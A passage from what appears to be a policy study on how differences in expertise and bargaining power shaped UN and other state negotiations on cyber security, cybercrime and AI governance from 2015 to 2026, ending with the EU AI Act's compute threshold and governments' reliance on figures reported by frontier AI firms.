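The 2015 experts also mentioned the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable". A lawyer would recognise these as the core of international humanitarian law, which limits what armed forces may do in war, but the experts did not name it. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) trace how the wording developed in *International law*, a chapter of a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In 2021 the sixth group named humanitarian law and noted that it applies only in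 situations of armed conflict. Some governments had feared that any mention of the laws of war would make attacks through computer networks look legitimate, and the word "only" partly addressed that fear. A delegate without legal training could have read both reports without noticing the change.

The fifth group, with 25 members, ended in 2017 without a report, partly because members disagreed over how international law applies, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher. Cuba's expert objected publicly to the draft's treatment of self-defence and the laws of war, and the American expert complained that some members refused to say how the law applied at all. More expertise would probably not have produced a report, because both sides had good lawyers but their governments wanted different things, and any member could block a report under the group's consensus rule.

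The reports that did pass shaped the later talks. When the talks opened to all states, many governments wanted to build on the *acquis*, the text that earlier groups had agreed. As a result, 193 governments now treat norms written by twenty as the starting point. A state that had no seat in 2015 could accept the norms or try to reopen them, and reopening agreed text is hard. The absent states may not have lost much, though, since the norms are mostly uncontroversial and developing countries such as Brazil, Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan had seats in 2015.

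In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. Russia sponsored one to create a working group open to all members, and the United States sponsored one to create the sixth expert group. Both bodies reported in 2021 and covered many of the same issues. Gronke and Steinbrecher find the working group's report less detailed on international law than the expert group's, but think it carried particular weight because every UN member had agreed to it.

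### Who speaks when every state may

A second working group met for 11 sessions between 2021 and 2025, chaired by Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, eds., 2026), a UNIDIR study, counted 3,210 spoken statements, 912 written statements and 198 working papers from states. Reading the written statements and working papers at 15 minutes each would have taken a delegate almost seven full working weeks.

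*Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) also counts the states that spoke at each session. There were 77 at the first and 88 at the last, with a peak of 92, so fewer than half of the UN's members spoke in their own name at each session. More states took part than this, because the count leaves out those that only joined a statement by a group such as the European Union. The number of African states that spoke rose the most, and in some sessions it was double what it had been.

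Dominioni and Persi Paoli observe that more states spoke in the general sessions than in the four sessions that negotiated a report, but the difference averaged only about one state. The last two negotiating sessions each had more speakers than the session before. Small delegations do not seem to have dropped out when drafting began.

Participation looks less equal when measured by how often states speak. *Capacity-building* (Makumane and Martynova, 2026) lists the delegations that spoke at least ten times on capacity-building, which covers training, equipment and other help for states with weak cyber defences. Russia spoke most often, followed by the European Union, the Netherlands, Iran and France. Of the 32 delegations on the list, only Egypt, South Africa and Ghana are African, and none is from the least developed countries, which most needed the help.

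Women made 37% of the interventions at the first session and more than half from the sixth session on, partly thanks to the Women in Cyber fellowship, which pays for women diplomats to attend.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli conclude that delegations became better at discussing the substance, partly because of simulations and exercises. That is plausible, but UNIDIR ran some of the workshops and training, so it is partly judging its own work. States may also have spoken more because the subject had become more urgent. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of AI chatbots both came during the group's mandate. Counting speakers is not enough to separate these causes or to show whether anyone changed the text.

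Published legal positions are a better sign of expertise, because a government needs lawyers to write one. A few states published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations as early as 2012, and many more have done so since about 2018. The Council of Europe counts 35 states, about 18% of the UN's members, and two international organisations that have published positions. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published theirs shortly before the working group's last session (CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, 2025). Talita Dias, who co-wrote a handbook on preparing such positions, says that the vast majority come from the Global North (University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*).

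The count overstates the gap, since the two organisations are the European Union and the African Union, and the African Union's common position represents 55 states. Still, international law develops partly through what states say and do, so lawyers arguing about the rules will cite the published views of a few dozen governments. Makumane and Martynova found wide agreement among delegates that a state unable to set out its legal position cannot help shape the rules that may later bind it.

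### A portal that passed and a fund that stalled

Developing countries brought many proposals to the working group. Two of them met similar objections from the same donor governments and had different fates.

India proposed a "global cybersecurity cooperation portal", a UN website that would help states find assistance. Its supporters argued that dozens of programmes already offered training, but that a ministry with few staff could not search them all. Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and others replied that similar websites already existed and that the UN should not duplicate them. Samoa, a small state that the portal was meant to help, agreed with them.

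During the July 2023 negotiation, New Zealand, the United States, Japan and Australia asked for the portal to be mentioned in the report's description of the discussion and kept out of its "recommended next steps". Only a recommended next step would have committed anyone to act, a difference like the one between an article and a resolution at the ITU. The final text included a promise of "continuing discussion".

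India later presented a detailed design that included a training calendar and a way to match needs with offers. The Philippines proposed a catalogue that states could choose assistance from. In July 2024 the working group merged the two ideas and agreed to set up the portal. It would begin as the official website of the group's permanent successor and gain other functions later. States did not decide whether the UN would use it to direct assistance or only to list what others offer.

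India got a portal, though less than it had asked for. Its persistence and workable draft seem to have helped. India is an unusual developing country, with a large foreign service, many engineers and seats in several of the earlier expert groups. The case shows that a developing country with enough staff can get an idea into a universal text, but it is weaker evidence of what Samoa or Malawi could do alone.

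The other proposal was a UN fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to pay for training and for delegates from poor countries to attend the talks. Iran, Pakistan and Syria were among the first to ask for a dedicated fund, in 2023, and by 2025 the African Group, Brazil and Egypt were also calling for one. They argued that a state should not have to depend on a donor government to pay for its delegates' travel, because the donor might expect something in return.

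The European Union, the United States and others called the fund premature in 2024. The working group asked the UN Secretariat to report on how it might work. In 2025 the same opponents said that the UN was short of money and that existing schemes already sponsored delegates. The first objection had some basis, since members owed the UN $760 million in contributions at the end of 2024.

The supporters also disagreed among themselves. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, welcomed donations from companies, but Russia and Nicaragua feared that companies and the governments behind them would use the money to influence recipients. Delegates could not agree on what help "without conditions" meant. Some thought it ruled out political demands by donors, while others thought it also ruled out asking recipients to show progress on the agreed norms. The final report left the question to the permanent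 successor.

The fund had many supporters, and they could draw on the Secretariat's paper for a design, but they did not have the money. Even if they had persuaded the General Assembly to vote for a fund, the vote could not have obliged anyone to pay into it. The main donors already ran their own programmes, so they lost little by waiting and kept control over whom they sponsored. Better lawyers might have settled the argument about conditions, but they could not have changed the donors' incentives. The portal cost much less, and the UN needed a website for its new forum anyway.

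Experts and poorer states sometimes agree. The directory of national contacts, which lets governments reach each other quickly in a cyber crisis, began in the expert groups. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces it from the 2013 and 2015 reports to its launch in May 2024, and notes that states often pointed to similar arrangements run by regional bodies in Europe, South-East Asia and the Americas. Only 27 states sent in views when the Secretariat asked how the directory should work, but 92 had named a contact by the launch. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) puts the number at 116 the following February.

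Taking part in the directory requires little. In the first test, the Secretariat emailed every contact and asked for a reply within 24 hours, which a small state can manage. Acting on a warning that arrives at night is harder, and many delegations said the directory would be of little use to them without training.

How Gafoor handled both proposals fits Tallberg's account of how chairs gain influence. He sent delegations questions before each session, which kept their statements on practical matters, and he moved in small steps. Makumane and Martynova credit this method with separating the decision to create something from the decision about who controls it. States could accept a portal without agreeing on its purpose. This caused problems later, when they found that they had understood the same words differently.

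### The treaty on cybercrime

In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for Russia's proposal to set up the committee that drafted the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against. Most of them already belonged to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, under which states make certain computer crimes illegal and help each other's police. If the talks failed, they would still have that treaty, while most African and Asian states would not.

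In 2021 the Assembly adopted a Brazilian amendment requiring a two-thirds majority in the committee if it could not reach consensus. Only 57% of the states that voted yes or no in 2019 had supported starting the negotiation, so Russia and its supporters could not finish it without some of their opponents.

Those opponents took part and did well on the wording. The committee's chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, worked with the UN's crime office to merge governments' proposals into a single draft, which prosecutors and justice ministry lawyers then negotiated in New York and Vienna. Much of the text came from older treaties. The computer offences closely follow the Budapest Convention, and the rules on cooperation draw on the UN's treaties against organised crime and corruption. Russia wanted a much longer list of crimes, including some covering online speech, but got 11 offences and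 the possibility of a later protocol.

Delegations that had worked with the Budapest Convention for two decades had a clear advantage here. Borrowing from the two UN treaties helped the other delegations, because almost every country had ratified them and had officials who knew their language. Officials in a small justice ministry could recognise much of the draft. Reusing familiar text may be one of the easier ways to narrow an expertise gap, though it also favours whoever wrote the original.

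The convention's list of offences is fairly short, but its rules on sharing electronic evidence also cover any "serious crime", which it defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government can therefore request evidence about many crimes unrelated to hacking. To judge the treaty's scope, delegates had to understand its legal definitions as well as its list of offences.

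Developing countries gained a treaty that they had helped to write, a network of contacts available at all hours, and a chapter on technical assistance. But the chapter mostly calls on parties to consider helping, according to their capacity, and does not specify any amounts of funding. The outcome was similar to that of the voluntary fund, although the cybercrime committee could vote and the working group could not. But outvoted governments could have declined to join the treaty, as with the 2012 telecoms treaty.

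The committee let companies and campaign groups attend and speak, and consulted them between sessions. Microsoft and an alliance of technology firms made some of the same criticisms as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They warned that governments could use the evidence rules against critics and journalists, and that police might prosecute researchers who break into systems to find and report their flaws. The convention allows states to limit the offence of unauthorised access to intruders with a dishonest purpose, but does not require them to. The firms probably knew more about this issue than most delegations, but they did not secure a binding protection for researchers.

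On human rights, the critics got part of what they wanted. At the final session in August 2024, Iran asked for votes to delete several safeguards and lost every vote by a wide margin. The committee then adopted the text by consensus, and the General Assembly did the same on 24 December.

The 2019 votes explain why the treaty exists, but expertise and states' ability to walk away together explain more of its content. These two influences are hard to separate because the states with the most experienced prosecutors were also the ones that could have walked away. Many of the companies that hold the evidence are American, so a treaty without the United States would have been much less useful to everyone else.

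More than 60 states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, including the United Kingdom and several EU members, but not the United States. It is open for signature until 31 December 2026, and other states can join after that. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Ratifying usually means changing criminal law, which requires legal staff that small ministries lack.

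### A permanent forum since 2026

The Global Mechanism, the working groups' permanent successor, held its organisational session in March 2026. It will hold a plenary every year and a review every five years. Its first chair is Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador.

The Global Mechanism's main novelty is a pair of thematic groups, one for specific threats and one for capacity-building. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, long statements in the working group's plenaries had left little room for technical depth, so states created the smaller groups. Argentina, speaking for fifteen delegations, had proposed the capacity-building group in early 2024, making it another idea, largely from developing countries, that reached the agreed text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of both groups for 7–11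 December 2026.

The design is meant to combine the depth of the old expert groups with universal membership. It also brings back the old problem that general diplomats can contribute less as meetings become more technical. To help with this, López announced a pool of experts and promised to send out questions before the groups meet, according to the summary of the July plenary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. She also put a developed and a developing country in charge of each group, pairing Australia with Egypt and the Netherlands with Malaysia. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that all members should have chosen these four states.

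Outside specialists could also help delegations that have none of their own, but states have objected to accrediting several of the organisations that applied. Some governments think this cuts the talks off from useful knowledge. Others answer that the agreed rules allow such objections, and that the objections keep the discussion from becoming politicised. Delegations with the fewest engineers probably lose the most when these organisations are excluded.

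Small delegations mostly take part through groups. In March, Nauru aligned itself with a statement that Solomon Islands made for the Pacific Islands Forum, then used its own time to explain that it was still writing national policies (UN transcript, *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*). This was an efficient use of one diplomat, because Solomon Islands covered the general points and Nauru added only what was particular to it. In July, Kiribati listed its national strategy and the four laws it had passed since 2021, and told the plenary that national action had limits that only cooperation could overcome (UN transcript). It wanted every threat that delegates described to lead to a concrete step.

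A permanent forum suits small states in some ways. Delegates no longer have to argue about what will replace the current group, and a diplomat who learns the subject can use that knowledge for years. But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the old groups agreed on texts largely because their mandates were running out. Without a deadline, a proposal can stay under discussion for a long time, and governments that can afford to keep specialists on it are better placed to wait. The proposal most likely to be delayed this way is the voluntary fund, which many developing countries asked the new forum in March to make a priority.

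## AI negotiations between states

Governments have negotiated about AI in small forums with selected members and at the UN, where every state has a seat. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General, compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the texts of the G7, the Bletchley summit and the Council of Europe's drafting group. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all seven, while 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's members, took part in none. Better-trained negotiators would have made no difference to those 118 countries, because they were absent from the negotiations.

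### UNESCO's recommendation, 2021

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was the first AI text that governments negotiated worldwide. In 2020 UNESCO's Director-General asked 24 experts from different regions to draft it. After a public consultation, government representatives negotiated the text online in the spring of 2021, and UNESCO's members adopted it that November. The United States, which had the most powerful AI companies, had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023.

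This procedure probably helped governments with few specialists, because an official who could not have written such a text could still comment on one. The resulting recommendation is broad, and China accepted it even though it advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But agreeing committed governments to little, since a recommendation leaves each one to decide what to do and asks it only to report back periodically. The case is therefore weak evidence of who would have prevailed if the text had placed burdens on governments.

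### The Council of Europe's treaty, 2022–2024

The Council of Europe was more selective when it negotiated its Framework Convention on AI. Besides its member states and the European Union, the negotiators came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part, nor did China or India. In early 2023 the detailed drafting moved to a group open only to states that might join the treaty, at the request of the United States, which did not want its negotiating positions to become public. Campaign groups could still attend the full meetings and comment on drafts, but they no longer saw the bargaining over wording.

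The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover public authorities and to let each state choose whether to extend it to companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well, as the EU's AI Act does.

The final clause, in article 3, gives each side part of what it wanted. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's own obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty therefore covers companies, but a government can meet the requirement with measures of its own design, which a delegate who read only the first half of the clause would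 miss. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

What each side could do without a deal explains this compromise better than a gap in expertise, since both sides had experienced lawyers who understood exactly what they were giving up. The EU already had binding rules for its own market, and the United States could continue without any treaty. But a convention on AI would have been worth much less to the Europeans without the country that hosts most of the leading companies, so the United States had reason to expect concessions. It signed the convention in September 2024.

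States that did not take part in the negotiations can join later if they are invited and all existing parties consent. Kenya, for example, could join, but only by accepting a text it had no part in negotiating.

### Summits by invitation, 2023–2026

The AI summits have no fixed membership. The host decides whom to invite and leads the drafting, so a guest country with one AI specialist receives a text that others have mostly settled. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 that endorsed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. The declaration focused on the most capable AI models and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski).

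At the Seoul summit in May 2024, only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries endorsed a longer statement, but China did not. France invited many more governments to the Paris summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired. China signed the Paris statement, which was mainly about inclusion and sustainable development, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

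As more countries attended the summits, the subject moved from catastrophic risk towards access to the technology, which many poorer countries care about more. The hosts and the American government also changed, so the summits alone cannot show which of these changes shifted the agenda. The summits also show how little a powerful state loses by declining to sign a voluntary text. The United States lost nothing it wanted by refusing to sign the Paris statement, which went ahead without the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

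### The Global Digital Compact, 2024

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, AI resolutions sponsored by the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The American resolution, adopted in March and co-sponsored by more than 120 countries, called for safe and trustworthy AI. China's, adopted in July, was about building AI capacity in developing countries. The government that drafts a resolution chooses its subject, and both governments had plenty of staff who could draft one.

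The larger negotiation was over the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reports that the United States, in a confidential paper, called any new UN panels, funds or mechanisms on AI "premature" and argued that existing bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO should do the work. Diplomats said those two bodies were making much the same case for themselves against the Secretary-General's technology envoy, who wanted a central role for the UN.

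The United States largely got what it wanted on money, but not on institutions. In March 2024 the UN's advisory body proposed a global AI fund with $10 billion to start. The draft compact of 1 April cut this to $100 million, all from voluntary contributions. The version that leaders adopted in September had no fund. Instead, they asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building, which he later did. But they committed the UN to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

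Some of the bargaining was over phrases that a newcomer might not notice. The April draft repeatedly referred to a "free, universal and secure" internet, a phrase China often uses. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Lynch that the usual wording was "open, global and interoperable", and that the new words were more subjective and nobody had defined them.

### Drafting the UN panel and dialogue, 2025

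The compact left open how the panel and dialogue would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks to settle this. The talks are unusually easy to follow because the UN published successive drafts. United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists 12 meetings with member states between January and June, an initial "zero draft" and four revisions. The two countries' ambassadors wrote the drafts themselves. They said in June that they had combined states' edits with their own "bridging proposals" where delegations disagreed (United Nations (2025)).

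The G77 asked early on for a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which a plenary of governments oversees the scientists. It made this request in February, in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), and added details in a second statement in March. The table compares the G77's main requests with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that states adopted on 26 August.

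| What the G77 requested | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| A plenary of governments, which would elect the panel's leadership | 40 experts in a personal capacity, who elect their own chairs |
| Power to commission studies on gaps that affect developing countries | A panel that summarises existing research |
| Fellowships or training through the panel | No fellowships |
| A separate track for governments, leading to policy recommendations | One plenary for everyone, with a segment for governments, and a summary by the chairs |
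| A dialogue that stays in one place and stands apart from other meetings | Two days a year, attached to other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Possibly a dedicated office | Staff support from existing UN resources |
| Openness about funding | Public disclosure of voluntary contributions |
| Fair geographical representation | A developing-country co-chair and at most two members of any nationality |

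The European Union's priorities were the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025). The EU secured both. The final text also requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the June draft only encouraged.

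It is harder to establish what the United States asked for in these talks. Its 2024 paper had opposed a panel and a fund, and the resolution created a panel without a fund. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", a word the drafters added in the second revision, and its work must exclude military uses. These terms suit a government that wants to limit the UN's role, but other governments wanted some of them too. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a different text and was the only state to oppose that text.

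Small changes in wording greatly changed the panel's remit. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the earlier compact. The third revision stated that the resolution itself focused on that domain, and the fourth limited the activities of the panel and the dialogue to it. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that such a limit could exclude the many AI systems with both civilian and military uses.

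The appointment of the experts changed even more. The zero draft of March would have created a committee of 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the next version, in which a committee of 20, half of them nominated by states, would have appointed the panel. Governments would also have met twice a year in a "Plenary on AI". This version was the closest the G77 came to its original design. By June the text no longer included the plenary or the committee, and the Secretary-General would propose the 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint.

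### How the text on capacity-building changed

The G77's first priority was capacity-building. The drafts show a concession on this subject and a partial retreat within six weeks. On 4 June, the list of topics for the dialogue covered it only with the words "capacity gaps". The G77 then said it could not support the draft. The next version, dated 24 June, expanded this into a commitment to discuss access to AI applications, computing power and skills in developing countries. It also added a paragraph in which the Assembly "decides" that the panel and dialogue "shall contribute", together with UN agencies, to international cooperation on capacity-building.

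In July, the United Nations' fourth revision weakened the verbs. It "stresses" that the new bodies will help to inform such efforts and "encourages" the agencies to take the bodies' work into account, and this wording was kept. The change may matter less than it seems, because agencies such as the ITU have their own governing bodies and the Assembly cannot order them to spend money. Still, "shall" would have given governments a stronger commitment to cite at later meetings.

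On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated this version as the final draft under a silence procedure, meaning the text would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day, a Friday. That was 8 p.m. in Nairobi and 5 a.m. on Saturday in Fiji. A diplomat who needed instructions from either capital had little more than one working day to compare the draft with the previous one, explain the differences and get an answer.

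The resolution of 26 August differs from the "final" draft, so evidently either somebody did object or the ambassadors reopened the text. The resolution restored the promise to give "due consideration" to experts nominated by governments and the limit of two members per nationality, both of which the draft had dropped. The draft had also called for negotiations on a declaration about AI governance, but the resolution calls only for "consultations" to agree on common understandings in 2027. This looks like a trade, in which states that wanted more control over nominations gave up a stronger political outcome. The published documents do not record who proposed it.

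### Staff, votes or market power

A shortage of staff does little to explain why the G77 did not get everything it wanted. The resolution has 12 numbered paragraphs and fills less than four pages, so one diplomat could follow the whole negotiation, unlike a radio conference with thousands of proposals. Kenya negotiated for the group throughout the eight months, which spared its smallest members the work. The group also described in detail the structure it wanted, which had a working precedent in the climate panel.

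The G77 has more than 130 members, over two-thirds of the General Assembly, and could have passed its own design, so a lack of votes does not explain the result either. Instead it joined a consensus on a text that left out much of what it had asked for. When the text was adopted, the G77 claimed to have shown "considerable flexibility" and said that nobody should mistake this for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. Its size probably helped it to win back language. The drafters expanded the capacity text after the group refused its support, and a resolution on including developing countries would have looked absurd without their backing.

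The group lacked a good outside option. If it had voted through an intergovernmental panel against European and American opposition, the panel would have lacked voluntary contributions, and perhaps cooperation, from the countries with the most AI researchers. The richer countries could have gone back to the G7, the OECD and the summits, where they already met. The result fits the bargaining model fairly well, because developing countries gained wording, seats and a forum, while the richer states avoided new obligations to pay.

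Governments also disagreed on principle. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes many Western governments as preferring an independent process led by experts, and many developing countries as putting state sovereignty first. European governments might have resisted a plenary of governments even if it had cost nothing. The two ambassadors also had influence because they wrote the draft, as Tallberg would expect. One represented Costa Rica, a G77 member, and the other Spain, an EU member, so a systematic tilt to either side is unlikely.

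### The vote on the panel, February 2026

The American position hardened after the resolution passed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. When the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with a state-owned bank.

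The other 72 members did not vote. European governments cast many of the 117 votes in favour, so dozens of G77 members must have missed a vote on a body that their group had demanded. This matches Panke's finding that poorly staffed states often do not vote, but one roll call cannot show why each state was absent. Some may have stayed away on purpose or been barred for unpaid dues.

The appointment of the experts is the clearest case of states deciding something about AI by vote. A majority could appoint them despite American opposition because it needed nothing from the United States to do so, but it could not make American companies share data with them.

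### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three scholars on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! About two dozen governments were therefore absent from the only AI forum open to all of them. The G77 had asked the organisers in advance for travel support (G77), but the resolution only encourages donors to provide it.

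The three scholars compared the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in the General Assembly that February, so the group's common text may leave out views held even by a country that sometimes speaks for it. The statements agreed most on access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on it. The scholars think this is where the dialogue could produce commitments.

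The dialogue produced no negotiated text, but its chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. López also chairs the UN's new forum on cyber security. El Salvador has about six million people, and its prominence in both fields suggests that one capable ambassador can give a small state a larger role than one would expect from its staff numbers. Under Tallberg's theory, the chairs' choice of what to include in the summary should also matter, because the next round starts from it.

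That round, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has the harder task of finding common understandings. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement difficult. The months before May should matter most, because governments that can assign someone to the preparatory consultations will help to define the priorities that the others receive.

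### The General Assembly and the ITU, autumn 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, leaders disagreed about the purpose of AI rules, but many wanted to help write them. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that the rules must be ones every state has had a chance to shape. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund for capacity-building, and Turkey called for a UN convention on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) also reports opposition to strict rules from Argentina and Nigeria, whose vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia".

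Finland and Norway launched an appeal, initially supported by 22 leaders, for independent testing of the most capable models before release. Pakistan's foreign minister took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". States' interests conflict because a country that already has advanced AI loses less from a limit on new models than one still trying to get access. An expert could tell Pakistan how dangerous a given model is, but not how much delay the country should accept.

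The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November dealt with AI as one item on a much longer agenda. More than 3,000 delegates met for three weeks. The priorities they agreed include the secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards, and help for developing countries to build skills (Gibson). These decisions direct an organisation that already has staff and a budget, and they place no limits on companies or on what governments do with AI. This probably made consensus easier than in the New York talks. The telecoms ministries that send most ITU delegates are also familiar with standards.

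### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, also negotiate with each other. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two countries' leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

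The other 191 UN members have no seat in the talks between China and the United States and no draft to compare with the result. They cannot easily raise military AI in the UN panel or dialogue, because it is outside the scope of both. Neither expertise nor votes can help a state in a negotiation between two others. China and the United States talk to each other because of their market and military power, as each controls technology that the other fears.

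A bilateral deal could still benefit everyone, as an arms control treaty between two nuclear powers does, and it might be quicker to reach than a universal one. But the two governments may well agree on incident channels before they agree on sharing technology, the G77's most frequent request.

### Exclusion or lack of capacity

People who want a larger role for developing countries disagree about what holds them back, and some think exclusion matters most. Okolo and Raji point out that frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence worldwide, although most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in writing them. China's vice foreign minister warned at the UN in 2025 that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". On this view, training more negotiators is of little use while their countries are excluded from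 the talks that produce the important texts.

The opposing view is that capacity must come first, because a seat in negotiations does little for a government that does not know what to ask for. Okolo and Raji also provide evidence for this view, reporting that by July 2025 only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. A delegate without a national policy has no position to defend. China urged the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led body, lists uneven governance capacity among the obstacles to cooperation. China also has an interest in capacity-building because it hopes to supply much of the technology.

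Events since 2021 support the first view for the treaty and the early summits. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa all have officials and academics who could have contributed to the Council of Europe's drafting, but none of those countries took part. The later UN talks support it less, because every country had a seat and the G77 still obtained mostly statements rather than concrete commitments. The capacity view does not explain that result either, since the group's negotiators knew what they wanted and said so clearly.

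Developing countries have won text on capacity-building in almost every forum that admitted them, but hardly any of it carries money or obligations.

| Text | What it offers on capacity | Money | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Support for low- and middle-income countries, and a method for assessing a country's readiness | No fixed sum | None beyond reporting |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Encouragement to help states outside the treaty | None | Parties must promote digital skills at home |
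| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | A report on ways to finance capacity-building | Voluntary | A report from the Secretary-General |
| Resolution on the panel and dialogue, 2025 | Discussion of computing, skills and access, and encouragement to UN agencies | Voluntary travel support | None on states |
| ITU conference, 2026 | Help with skills as part of the ITU's work | No separate fund announced | On the ITU, not on its members |

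Even if well funded, these promises might do little for negotiators. Most of the text is about computing power, AI applications and technical skills in the wider economy, which could take a decade to affect who represents a country at the UN. Only the clause on travel would directly bring more people to the negotiations. A government that wants to negotiate better outcomes by the New York dialogue in May 2027 needs something smaller and faster, such as a lawyer who understands how changing "decides" to "encourages" alters a paragraph's effect.

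## What only companies know: governments and frontier AI firms

Rules about AI models depend on facts that often only the frontier companies subject to those rules know, such as how an unreleased model behaved in recent tests, what the tests cost, and whether a cheaper safeguard would have worked as well. Lawyers can tell a government how changing a verb affects a resolution, but they usually can't supply these facts.

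Hiring engineers does not close this gap, just as it would not give a government the satellite operator's unpublished figures. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that states keep strong powers over markets and firms, while frontier companies increasingly control the technical decisions and expertise that effective rules depend on. A government can therefore ban a model, but may lack the technical knowledge to decide which models to ban.

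Companies' knowledge affects the rules because companies supply facts to the rule-writers, send staff to help with the drafting, and employ many of the experts governments would need to check the result.

### Facts that come from the regulated firm

The EU's AI Act shows how a rule can depend on a company's own figures. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models have extra duties.

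Suppose outsiders know that a company trained a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips do 5 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the threshold after about 23 days. The model is below the threshold if training lasted 20 days and above it if training lasted 25, and only the company knows how long it lasted. The Act requires the company to notify the Commission, so the regulator normally learns that the rule applies from the firm that has to obey it. Fines for false information make these notices more reliable than statements a company could falsify without penalty.

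Governments find it harder to check claims about the burden of regulation, such as a company's estimate that a proposed test would delay its releases by two months. A government that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty and chooses its own measures for companies would need such estimates to design those measures.

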